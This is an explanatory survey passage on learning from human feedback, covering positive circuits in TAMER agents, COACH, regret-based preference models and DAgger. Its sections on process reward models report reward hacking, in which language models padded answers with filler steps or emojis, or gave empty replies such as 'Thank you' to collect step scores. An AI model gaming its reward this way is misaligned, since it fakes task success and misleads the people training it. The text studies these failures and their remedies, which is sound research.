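Many people also used reward to tell Sophie what to do next. The instructions described the messages as feedback, but for eight people, fewer than half of their messages about objects were about the one Sophie had just used. Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. No step of the recipe calls for leaving it there, so these people almost certainly meant "pick that up". An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm instead credits the reward to the action the agent has just taken.

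People gave feedback at a rising rate over the first three quarters of training, by the end of which many were giving about one signal per action. Thomaz and colleagues had expected the rate to fall as people got used to the game. They think people gave more feedback once they saw that it worked. Trainers sent fewer messages about particular objects over time, apparently because they noticed that these messages made no difference.

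This was a small study of a single task, and a software error cut four sessions short. But Knox and Stone (2014) found the same preference for praise in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, when they reexamined the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game had given more praise than punishment.

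### Positive circuits

Generosity does little harm when the agent considers only the next reward. It becomes a problem when the agent adds up future rewards.

Suppose a trainer is teaching an agent to walk to a door 19 steps away. The trainer gives a reward of 1 for each step closer, 0 for a step back, and 10 for arriving, which ends the task. An agent that steps forward and back forever averages 0.5 per step, which is worth about 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 with a discount factor of 0.99. The reward for arriving is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁸ = 8.3 at the start, and the 18 rewards along the way add 16.5. Walking to the door is therefore worth about 25, half as much as stepping forward and back forever.

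| Discount factor | Walking to the door | Stepping forward and back forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 24.9 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 28 | unlimited |

Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. At a discount factor of 1, an agent can earn more reward by endlessly repeating a loop whose total is positive than by collecting any finite reward for reaching the goal. The bicycle had the same problem, but a designer could correct its reward formula, whereas here the reward comes from people who are behaving naturally.

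The problem also accounts for a previously unexplained difference in how designers set the discount factor. Designers of ordinary reinforcement learning agents rarely set it below 0.9, but those who worked with human trainers had often chosen lower values, such as 0.75 for Sophie, 0.7 for the chat-room agent Cobot and 0 for TAMER.

Knox and Stone tested the idea first on Mountain Car. They took models of 19 trainers' rewards from earlier TAMER sessions and had reinforcement learning agents maximize each one at a range of discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car failing to reach the goal before time ran out, and at 0.99, 18 did. For a given model, the agents that performed worst generally collected the most predicted human reward.

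These trainers had been teaching agents with a discount factor of 0, so they had no chance to adapt to one that planned ahead. For a live test, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which keeps TAMER's model of the trainer but calculates the long-term value V of every state. When each action has a predictable result, the update is

V(s) = max over actions a of [predicted reward for a in s + γV(s′)]

The test task was a maze with 30 squares, in which the shortest path to the goal took 19 steps. The program updated the value of each square about 40 times between steps. The agent therefore behaved almost as well as possible for the reward it had learned, so if it failed to reach the goal, the cause was probably the objective rather than poor planning.

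Forty-two people, recruited online, trained agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Fewer agents learned to reach the goal reliably as the discount factor increased. Thirty-five of the 42 learned reward functions contained at least one loop whose rewards added up to a positive total. Half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward still created such a loop. At high discount factors, the successful trainers were the ones who punished most. One person training an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 reported that the reward key had little effect and that only punishment worked.

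If the reward were always negative, the agent would stop going in loops, because every extra step would lower its total reward. Knox and Stone rejected this remedy because it works only if every way of ending the task is good. If the maze also contained a pit near the start, an agent that received only punishment would head for the pit to end the task sooner.

### Making the task continue

Their preferred remedy was to continue the task after the agent reaches the goal. The program returns the agent to the start, and the agent treats the move as an ordinary step. In the door example, the direct route now earns a total reward of 28 every 19 steps, or about 1.5 per step, compared with 0.5 for stepping back and forth.

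Making the task never end works because higher rewards from the trainer then no longer give the agent a reason to delay. If the trainer adds 1 to every reward, every policy gains the same amount, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, whereas in a task that ends, the policies that take longest gain most.

When Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form, agents did about equally well at all discount factors below 1. The researchers describe the result at 0.99 as the first success in training a far-sighted agent on live human reward.

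The far-sighted agents could also often reach the goal without following their usual path. Of the 19 that learned the task with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten squares off that path. When the researchers blocked the path, nine of the 19 found a way round, compared with only one of the 14 successful agents at 0.9 and none at lower values. An agent with a discount factor of 0 has learned which steps earn approval, so it has little to guide it when those steps become impossible. An agent that plans ahead can use what the trainer has taught it about the goal.

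But the remedy depends on updating every state, which is practical in a maze of 30 squares and impossible in most real tasks. Programs for larger problems usually update mainly the states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone built a version that did this, and its agents took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They suspect the cause was again praise, which quickly gave nearby states positive values while distant ones stayed at their initial value of 0, so the agent kept returning to places it already knew.

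Another experiment added a pit. In the version where reaching the pit or the goal ended the task, the weaker planner did better than VI-TAMER on some measures, probably because it was worse at finding the loops. Knox and Stone still recommended that practical systems ignore future reward.

### Padding in language models

InstructGPT received one reward for each whole answer and none partway through. Developers later began to use process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning normally adds those scores together.

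*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested adding scores for reasoning steps to the reward used to train a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters. Rewarding only correct final answers raised the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 24.90% to 30.58%. Adding the step scores cut accuracy to 11.16% after one pass through the training data, and further training made it worse.

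The model had learned to pad its answers. In one example, the first five steps of a solution scored between 0.93 and 0.98 each. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each. The whole answer earned 146.42. In the group's main settings, a correct final answer earned only 5, so 34 filler steps averaging 0.15 each would earn more than a correct answer.

The parallel with positive circuits is close. Each step brings a positive reward, the rewards add up without discounting, and finishing the answer cuts them off. There are differences, though:

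- The positive scores didn't come from encouraging trainers. The group labelled steps automatically, by checking whether another model could reach the right answer from there, and the resulting scores run from 0 to 1. Even a useless step earns something.
- A growing text never returns to an earlier state, so the model isn't literally going round in a loop.
- The language model also had an accurate reward for the final answer, which Knox and Stone's agents lacked. It was simply too small to outweigh the padding.

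Reward models trained on comparisons would have a similar weakness if someone added up their scores over steps. The scores have no natural zero point, so they could all be well above zero or well below it. The sum would then favor long answers if the scores were positive and short answers if they were negative.

### Clipping, differences and minimums

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

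new reward = min(score − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.95 gets no reward and a filler step that scores 0.15 gets a penalty of 0.35. This is essentially the punishment-only strategy that Knox and Stone rejected. It is safer here because a program checks the final answer, so a model that stops early without solving the problem does not get the main reward.

The other remedy, which they call Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step gets its full score and the last gets zero. Suppose the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The four rewards are then 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, for a total of 0.9. If the model inserts two filler steps that score 0.2 each before the last step, the rewards become 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0, 0.2 and 0. The total is still 0.9, so adding the filler steps doesn't increase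 it.

The cancellation resembles that in potential-based shaping, which guarantees that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. Delta lacks this guarantee because the score of the first step, which the model chooses, remains in the total.

Delta also resembles TAMER in that the scores for later steps drop out, as they would with a discount factor of 0. Gao and colleagues show that, for every step except the last, the total reward from that step onwards is its own score plus the full reward for the final answer.

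Both remedies stopped the collapse, but the step scores then added little. Accuracy was 30.30% with clipping, 30.68% with Delta and 31.44% with both, compared with 30.58% for the final-answer reward alone. Results were similar on five other models of up to 7 billion parameters when each gave its single most likely answer. The gains were usually below one percentage point, and one model did slightly worse.

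Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the summing of scores itself. Their process reward model learned from human judgments of whether each step was correct. Although it could give negative scores, training a 7-billion-parameter model on the summed scores collapsed by training step 25. General remarks about how to approach a problem scored higher than attempts to solve it, so the model learned to produce only the remarks.

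An alternative method scores an answer by its worst step, so extra steps can never raise the score and a good opening can't make up for a later mistake. Training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 39.5% before training.

It lasted only until around step 270, when the model began to give irrelevant or empty answers such as "Thank you". The process reward model scored these highly because it couldn't detect that nothing else would follow. An earlier variant had failed because it penalized answers with more steps, until the model wrote everything as one enormous step. Removing the reward for length evidently doesn't make the scores reliable. Supplying the correct final answer for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the best average to 53.3%.

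Recent surveys still treat this as an unsolved problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists clipping and Delta among the remedies for repetition and padding. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) repeats the diagnosis that summed step scores are a primary cause, and warns that each added reward gives a model something else to exploit.

### Whether the newer work draws on the older

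Neither Gao and colleagues' paper nor the main text of Cheng and colleagues' paper cites the work on potential-based shaping or any study of human trainers. The finding that an agent will put off finishing to collect step rewards therefore looks like a rediscovery, as does Delta's use of cancelling differences. This isn't certain, because Gao's group uses the term "reward shaping" and may have known more of that literature than it cited.

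Recent work still draws on potential-based shaping. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) cites Ng, Harada and Russell to justify rewriting a bonus for good reasoning as a difference in potential. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) cites them to explain why its own generated rewards lack the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides, and notes that repeated per-step bonuses can favour delay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which is teaching material, presents the formula as the fix for an agent that circles a checkpoint forever.

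*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) cites the theorem but doesn't fully meet its conditions. The method adds a learned bonus to the reward model's score. Training pushes this bonus towards the potential-based form but doesn't guarantee it. Chu reports better results than standard methods on four benchmarks, and also reports that the remaining deviation from that form is beneficial. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changing which answers are best, which the theorem was meant to rule out.

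## Working out what a person's feedback means

Positive circuits arise when an agent treats praise as something to collect. But suppose a dog walks up a garden path towards the house and its owner says "good dog". The owner could mean several things:

- "Here is something you like, so do whatever gets you more of it."
- "That step was correct."
- "That was better than what you usually do."
- "You couldn't have done better."

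An algorithm that learns from praise has to assume what the praise means, and it may learn the wrong behaviour if the person giving it meant something else.

### Incentives or comments

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task that separates the first two meanings. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left of a grid of nine tiles, and its house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and a garden fills the other four tiles. Thirty-nine people watched 24 dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

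A dog walks up, up and right along a path, then down twice through a garden and left to where it started. An owner who comments on each step would praise the three steps along the path and the step out of the garden, and punish the other two. If praise counts as +1 and punishment as −1, each lap earns 4 − 2 = 2, so a dog that wanted praise would keep circling forever. The feedback people actually gave averaged 1.20 per lap.

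The group's longer study, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), also reports what these people thought a dog would enjoy. Thirty-five of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Judging by their own answers about what dogs like, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would find worth repeating.

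Fifteen people judged each step on its own, praising correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the rest of the task.

Ho and colleagues then had 540 people teach learners that responded to them. Some of these learners tried to maximize their total feedback. Others used it as evidence about what the teacher wanted, by considering every possible target behaviour and applying Bayes' rule:

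P(target | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target) × P(target)

People could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the evidence-based learners into the house. The others often walked about collecting praise. Simulated teachers succeeded with these learners by giving a large reward for arriving and nothing for the steps along the way. But people whose dogs were exploiting their praise did not reduce it any more than other teachers did. The results were similar when the pupil was a four-year-old boy.

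The pupils were all cartoons on a tiny grid, and people might be more careful with a real animal. But the teachers' failure to adapt is strong evidence against the incentive reading, because they could see that their feedback wasn't working. In a follow-up, *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020), people expected a punishment that sent a message without causing the offender any loss to work as well as one that did cause a loss.

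### What silence means

If we treat feedback as a message, silence can also carry meaning. TAMER ignores silence. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014) worked out when ignoring silence wastes information.

In their model, a trainer first decides whether an action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seemed correct, and μ₋ after one that seemed wrong. The chance of silence is therefore

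- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct action
- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong action

Suppose ε is 0.05. A trainer who mostly praises and rarely punishes might have μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. This trainer is silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones, so silence strongly suggests that the action was wrong. For a trainer who mostly punishes, the numbers are reversed and silence suggests that the action was right. If μ₊ and μ₋ are both 0.1, silence is equally common after right and wrong actions, so it gives no evidence either way.

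Loftin and colleagues studied which strategies people use by asking them to train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a field. Two of their three studies recruited partly from dog-training communities. The third used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and sometimes replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow.

| Usual feedback | Sessions in the first two studies | Sessions in the third study |
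|---|---|---|
| Praise and punishment | 93 | 446 |
| Praise only | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment only | 6 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 10 |

The most common strategy thus depended on who the trainers were. Many dog trainers are taught to reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour, and in the first study, people with more experience training dogs were more likely to do this. An algorithm tuned on feedback from the Mechanical Turk workers would learn little when the dog trainers gave no feedback, even though their silence was informative.

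Some trainers also changed how they gave feedback during a session. In the first study, about one in six of the sessions that began with only praise ended with both praise and punishment. Trainers in the first two studies also gave roughly 8.5% of their explicit feedback the wrong way round, in some cases because they pressed the wrong button.

### Judging against current behaviour

Loftin's model and TAMER both assume that a trainer's response to an action doesn't depend on how well the learner has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested that assumption with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. For the first two rounds, each dog either walked through the green tiles, took a safe detour, or took the shortest safe route. In the third round every dog took the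 detour, and the researchers compared people's responses to the first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

People apparently judged how behaviour had changed. They gave the same step average feedback of 9.8 when it followed bad behaviour, −18.3 when it followed middling behaviour and −10.8 when it followed good behaviour.

Reinforcement learning already had a quantity for this, called the advantage:

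A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total future reward the agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy. Q(s,a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first and then follows that policy. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is positive when an action is better than what the agent would do on average and negative when it is worse.

Suppose the route through the green is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 8. Assume also that a dog that starts the detour will finish it. Then Q is 6 in every case, but V depends on what the dog had been doing.

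| Earlier behaviour | V | Advantage of the detour | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green | 2 | 4 | 9.8 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Shortest safe route | 8 | −2 | −10.8 |

The advantage correctly predicts praise after bad behaviour and punishment after good behaviour, but it wrongly predicts a response close to zero to middling behaviour. The averages of −18.3 and −10.8 did not differ statistically significantly, but both were clearly below zero. Perhaps people were also annoyed that the dog had not improved, or were partly judging it against the best route.

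If feedback reflects the advantage, praise for an action should also fade once the agent always takes it, because V then equals Q and the advantage is zero. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, people praised a dog less as it improved, but they still praised it a fair amount after it had performed perfectly for seven days.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. That estimate is on average equal to the advantage. COACH replaces the critic with a person. If θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy π, α for the step size and f for the person's feedback, the update is

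θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ ln π(a|s)

The last term is the direction of change that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. Praise moves the policy in that direction and punishment moves it the opposite way. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy improves on average until no small change would make it better.

This also solves part of the problem that generous trainers caused for earlier agents. If a trainer adds the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state, the average update doesn't change, because the extra pushes toward each action, weighted by how often the agent takes it, cancel out. This holds only if the trainer responds to every action.

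For robots that act quickly, the program linked each feedback signal to what happened about 0.2 seconds earlier and kept a fading record of recent actions. For a signal of +1 or −1, it used a record that halved in strength about every half second. For a signal of +4, it used one that took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions at once.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. In one, the robot had to go back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, and TAMER forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. In the other, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole sequence, but TAMER can't learn from a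 reward for such a long series of actions.

TAMER could unlearn a behavior because the trainer praised it. The trainer first gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward. The earlier rewards had led TAMER to predict a large reward for staying still, so the single, smaller reward lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. With COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

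This comparison involved one expert trainer who knew how COACH worked and used strategies that suited it. It shows that the two interpretations of praise lead to different behaviour on a real robot, but it doesn't establish which algorithm works better for ordinary people.

### What a comparison measures

Comparisons avoid some of these problems because nobody has to choose a number or decide when to give feedback. But learning from them still requires an assumption about what makes a person prefer one clip to another. Christiano's group assumed a summed-reward model, in which people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, subject to some randomness.

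Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a simple case in which the summed-reward model fails. An agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, although nearly everyone would presumably prefer the first.

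Their alternative is based on regret, which measures how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end))

V\* is the future reward available to an agent that acts perfectly from then on. If the start is five steps from the goal, V\*(start) is −5. The agent that moves away ends up seven steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The agent that moves closer ends up three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Putting the difference in regret into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

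Regret is also the negative of the advantage, summed over the clip, but the advantage is now measured against perfect behaviour instead of the agent's current behaviour. The detour that trainers of bad dogs praised would always count against the dog under this model.

The models also differ in how luck affects a person's preferences. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and declining it brings 0. The gamble earns 0.5 on average, so it is worth taking. If the prize were 9, it would lose 0.5 on average. Someone who judges only outcomes, without error, prefers winning to declining and declining to losing in both cases, so their comparisons can't show whether the agent should gamble. Someone who judges decisions prefers gambling to declining when the prize is 11, even in a clip where the gamble loses.

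Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover the best policy, but that those based on summed reward sometimes are not. One such case is a task that can end early. If the reward for each step in the example above were +1 instead of −1, the best policy would be to avoid the goal, but people who judged equally long clips by their total reward would still make the same choices.

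To test whether summed reward or regret better describes people's preferences, researchers collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a van making deliveries on a grid. The average prediction loss, the same measure used to train reward models, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. The summed-reward model typically gave about 54% probability to the choice a person made, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model fit better, but it left much of people's choices unexplained.

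The choice of model mattered most when there was little data. With about 90 preferences or fewer, the regret model produced a near-optimal driver more often than the other model did, but both always produced one with about 180 or more.

### Chat training with a discount factor of zero

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked what happens if people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward. The program fits a score to each step so that the totals predict people's choices. If those choices depend on regret, the scores are advantages relative to perfect behaviour, and the developer mistakes them for rewards and uses them that way.

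In the example with the goal, the true reward is −1 for any step, while the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that adds up advantages still heads for the goal, because that is the only way to keep its total at 0. This works at any discount factor. The advantages also make learning faster, since they are the rewards that potential-based shaping would produce with V\* as the potential.

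Errors matter more in learned scores, because these have no natural zero. If every score were 3 too high, a step towards the goal would earn 3 and a step away 1, so an agent maximizing its total score would do best by never reaching the goal. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest taking the action with the highest score at each step, which is the right way to use an advantage.

They argue that developers of chat models do this already. The training of InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Llama 2 gave each reply a single reward and ignored later turns of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. In PPO, the model chooses the words of a reply one after another, but those choices are not turns because the user sees only the finished reply.

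Suppose a student asks for help with an equation, and a labeller scores two replies, one that gives the solution and one that gives a hint that lets the student solve it. The code that picks the highest-scoring reply is the same whether the score is a reward or an advantage. If the score is a reward for the current turn alone, picking this way means using a discount factor of 0, which ignores whatever the student learns later, and Knox and colleagues call this choice unexplained. If the score is an advantage, the labeller has already accounted for the later benefit, so picking the highest-scoring reply is correct.

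If they are right, the quality of long conversations depends on how far ahead labellers think. A labeller who spends a minute comparing two replies and prefers the one with the full solution teaches the model to give full solutions, and nothing later in training corrects this.

The argument rests on several assumptions:

- Labellers judge replies by regret. The evidence comes from people who had learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game, whereas nobody can give a chat labeller the true reward for a conversation.
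- Labellers can tell roughly what the best reply would lead to. This is plausible for a request to fix a typo and much less so for medical or legal advice.
- The rest of the conversation will go as well as possible. A hint is only worth giving if the model can follow it up, and the labeller may not know whether it can.

Comparisons of single replies to the same prompt can't test the first assumption, because the program can fit them equally well with rewards or advantages. The argument therefore gives a more consistent explanation of a method that already works, and doesn't predict that current chat models should behave differently.

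### Fitting the model to people, or people to the model

Some recent papers try to improve models of how people choose. *SP3O* (2026) criticizes the regret model for requiring people to know or estimate the advantage, and proposes a model between regret and summed reward. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people compare an answer with alternatives they imagine, and includes regret in an update similar to DPO's.

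In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and tried to get people to answer the way the program assumes. They tested three methods, again using the delivery game.

Showing people the total reward or the regret of each clip made their choices follow that measure more closely. The method is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward that the program is supposed to learn.

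Teaching people to calculate one of the measures also changed their choices, with ten people in each group. Teaching them to calculate regret led to better learned rewards. Teaching them to calculate summed reward led to worse ones, even though their choices matched the summed-reward model more closely. In a new game about a spaceship, people taught summed reward still followed that model. Those taught regret were no closer to the regret model than untrained people, who were already fairly close to it. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired them.

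The easiest method was to change the question. The standard version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted people's choices towards summed reward by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which "reflects better decision-making" shifted them towards regret, but with nine people in each group, that shift could have been chance. Both new versions led to better learned rewards.

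This suggests that a company could change what its reward model learns by rewording one line of its labelling instructions. But nobody in these experiments judged chat replies, and a question that works for paths on a grid might not work for the student's equation.

### What current training uses

Preference fine-tuning treats people's choices as evidence, as Ho and colleagues would recommend, but then turns that evidence into a score for the model to maximize. Its treatment of choices as evidence resembles the communication account but comes from the statistics of paired comparisons.

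People who label data also appear to use their labels to communicate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would be used to train a learning system, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. A reward model trained on the assumption that such answers only report preferences will misrepresent what those people prefer.

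Comparisons between replies have largely replaced COACH's way of handling shifting standards. A labeller who has become harder to please judges both replies more harshly, so the difference between them may hardly change. Ratings of single replies still have the problem, because a reply that earned a thumbs-up from someone used to a weak model might not earn one from someone used to a better model. Like COACH, PPO uses advantages, but a program estimates them from the reward model's scores.

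Developers seem to have dropped the lesson of modelling each trainer's strategy. Interpreting silence matters less when labellers have to rank every reply, but labellers still differ. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to a 2025 study in which labellers interpreted the same principles differently. But InstructGPT's reward model gives a reply one score, regardless of who judged it. Companies may correct for this in ways they haven't published.

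Chat model developers who set the discount factor to 0 were probably rediscovering a choice Knox had already justified for TAMER. Knox argued that a trainer's feedback already accounts for the future, and later applied similar reasoning to these chat models, whose developers had not given that reason.

The regret model remains mostly a research idea, since training on single replies works the same way without it. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, training on several turns is not yet widespread. Developers who move to whole conversations will need to know whether their scores already account for later turns. If they do, adding them up could count the same benefit more than once.

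## Correcting a learner on its own mistakes

Feedback is most useful where the learner still makes mistakes. A simple way to give feedback there is to watch what the learner currently does and correct its mistakes.

### Paint, view, correct

*A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) describes Crayons, a program for designers who wanted a camera to follow an object but knew nothing about image processing. To build a hand tracker, the designer opens a few photographs and paints some strokes of "skin" on the hands and "background" elsewhere. The program learns from the painted pixels, then tints the whole picture to show its guesses.

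In their example, the first version misclassified much of the hand as background, so the designer painted "skin" over the parts it had missed. The second version detected most of the hand but also misclassified some of the background as skin, and another round of painting corrected that. The designer could also erase a stroke.

For this to feel interactive, the program had to learn from as many as 200,000 pixels, each described by about 150 measurements, in under three seconds. Fails and Olsen used a decision tree, which sorts pixels by asking yes-or-no questions about the measurements. To save time, the program considered only the middle fifth of the possible cut-offs for each question. They accepted a somewhat weaker learner because people could correct it more often.

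Five people with brief training built four trackers each. They stopped when a tracker agreed with careful hand labelling on 98% of pixels.

| Object to track | Fastest (min:sec) | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3:28 | 7:00 | 5:20 |
| Paper cards on a table | 1:25 | 3:35 | 2:30 |
| Robot car on a carpet | 0:27 | 1:28 | 1:02 |
| Laser spot | 0:11 | 1:56 | 0:39 |

People who painted only a little between checks tended to finish sooner than those who painted a lot. But the test was small, and nobody used a version without the loop for comparison. The 98% figure also seems to refer to the photographs people had been painting on, so it is weak evidence of how the trackers would do on new ones.

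### What people see and whether they can undo it

In *CueFlik*, Fogarty, Tan and colleagues (2008) studied what a program should show people between corrections. CueFlik reordered web image search results by visual style. To teach it what a product photo looks like, a person dragged in some pictures that fitted and some that didn't, and the program worked out which properties, such as colour or texture, distinguished the two groups.

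Twelve people tried six versions of the display on searches that returned about 1,000 images each. The researchers hid ten target images and measured how far each finished rule moved them up the ranking. Some displays showed the whole ranking, and others showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. With the shorter displays, people built better rules from fewer examples in less time.

Fogarty and colleagues suspect that the full ranking drew people's attention to the middle, where the program was least certain. People kept correcting small errors there, and the program may have learned irrelevant details of odd images. Some displays also included images chosen by active learning, but those images did not improve the rules.

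A second study, with 20 people in 2009, replaced the best and worst matches with a varied sample from each side. Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2011) explain in *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* that labelling the very best matches teaches the program little, because they look so much like the examples a person has already given. With the varied sample, the hidden targets finished at an average position of 178, compared with 223 for the best and worst matches. People also spent an average of 197 seconds on the task instead of 176.

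With both displays, people built a better rule earlier in the session, then made it worse by adding more examples. At their best, the rules put the targets at average positions of 128 and 149. Some people noticed that the results were getting worse but had no way to go back to the earlier rule.

The team therefore added an undo function. *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2010) reports that it helped people build better final rules for difficult concepts in the same amount of time. People used it in 68% of the tasks where they had it. One person said that working without it "felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".

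The same study tested a graph of each version's estimated reliability. The program calculated this estimate by holding back one example at a time and checking whether the others predicted it. People with the graph took longer and did more work, but their rules were no better. One admitted trying to make the graph go up instead of looking at the pictures.

### When one mistake leads to another

An agent that acts in sequence helps determine what it sees next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph doesn't change the next one. Suppose a program learns to drive by imitating an expert who always keeps to the middle of the road. If it steers slightly wrong and reaches the edge, it sees a view that none of the demonstrations contained. It is then more likely to steer wrong again, which takes it even further from the situations it learned from.

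Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Suppose the program disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, and each of the T steps in a task costs between 0 and 1. Then

program's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the last term is 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is the maximum for a task of 100 steps, so a program that imitates the expert 99% of the time could still fail at every step.

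In some tasks the damage really does grow this way. Suppose a program learns from perfect examples to write a row of identical letters, all A or all B, and what it learns is to copy the previous letter. If it makes a slip in a row of A's, it goes on faithfully copying B's until another slip turns them back. Ross and colleagues quote a formula that fits this case:

expected mistakes = T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

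| Length of the row (T) | Worst case (T²ε) | Mistakes when copying the previous letter | Mistakes if slips did not spread (Tε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 1 |

More perfect examples would not help, because "copy the previous letter" and "copy the first letter" both fit them. The two rules give different results only in rows that already contain a mistake.

### DAgger

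Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects examples of exactly this kind:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program learns to imitate the expert.
2. The program performs the task, and the expert says what to do in each situation it reaches.
3. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and learns again from the whole set.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the version that does best on separate test runs.

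In the letter task, the expert would see the row AAB and answer "A". Copying the previous letter no longer fits the data, but copying the first letter does.

The new guarantee is

program's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε + a constant

Here ε measures disagreement in the situations the program itself encounters. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1, and for T = 100 and ε = 0.01 the middle term is 1 instead of 100. If a wrong turn of the wheel takes five costly steps to correct, u and the middle term are both 5. If a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u may be close to 100, and the guarantee is no better than before.

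It also rests on other assumptions:

- The expert can say what to do in situations that an expert would never get into. For a person, this may mean steering a car that doesn't respond to the wheel.
- The program can learn to do well in all these situations at once. They are more varied than the expert's own, so ε may be larger than it was under plain imitation.
- There are enough rounds, roughly in proportion to uT, with unlimited data in each.
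- The training loss is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, which is generally untrue of neural networks.

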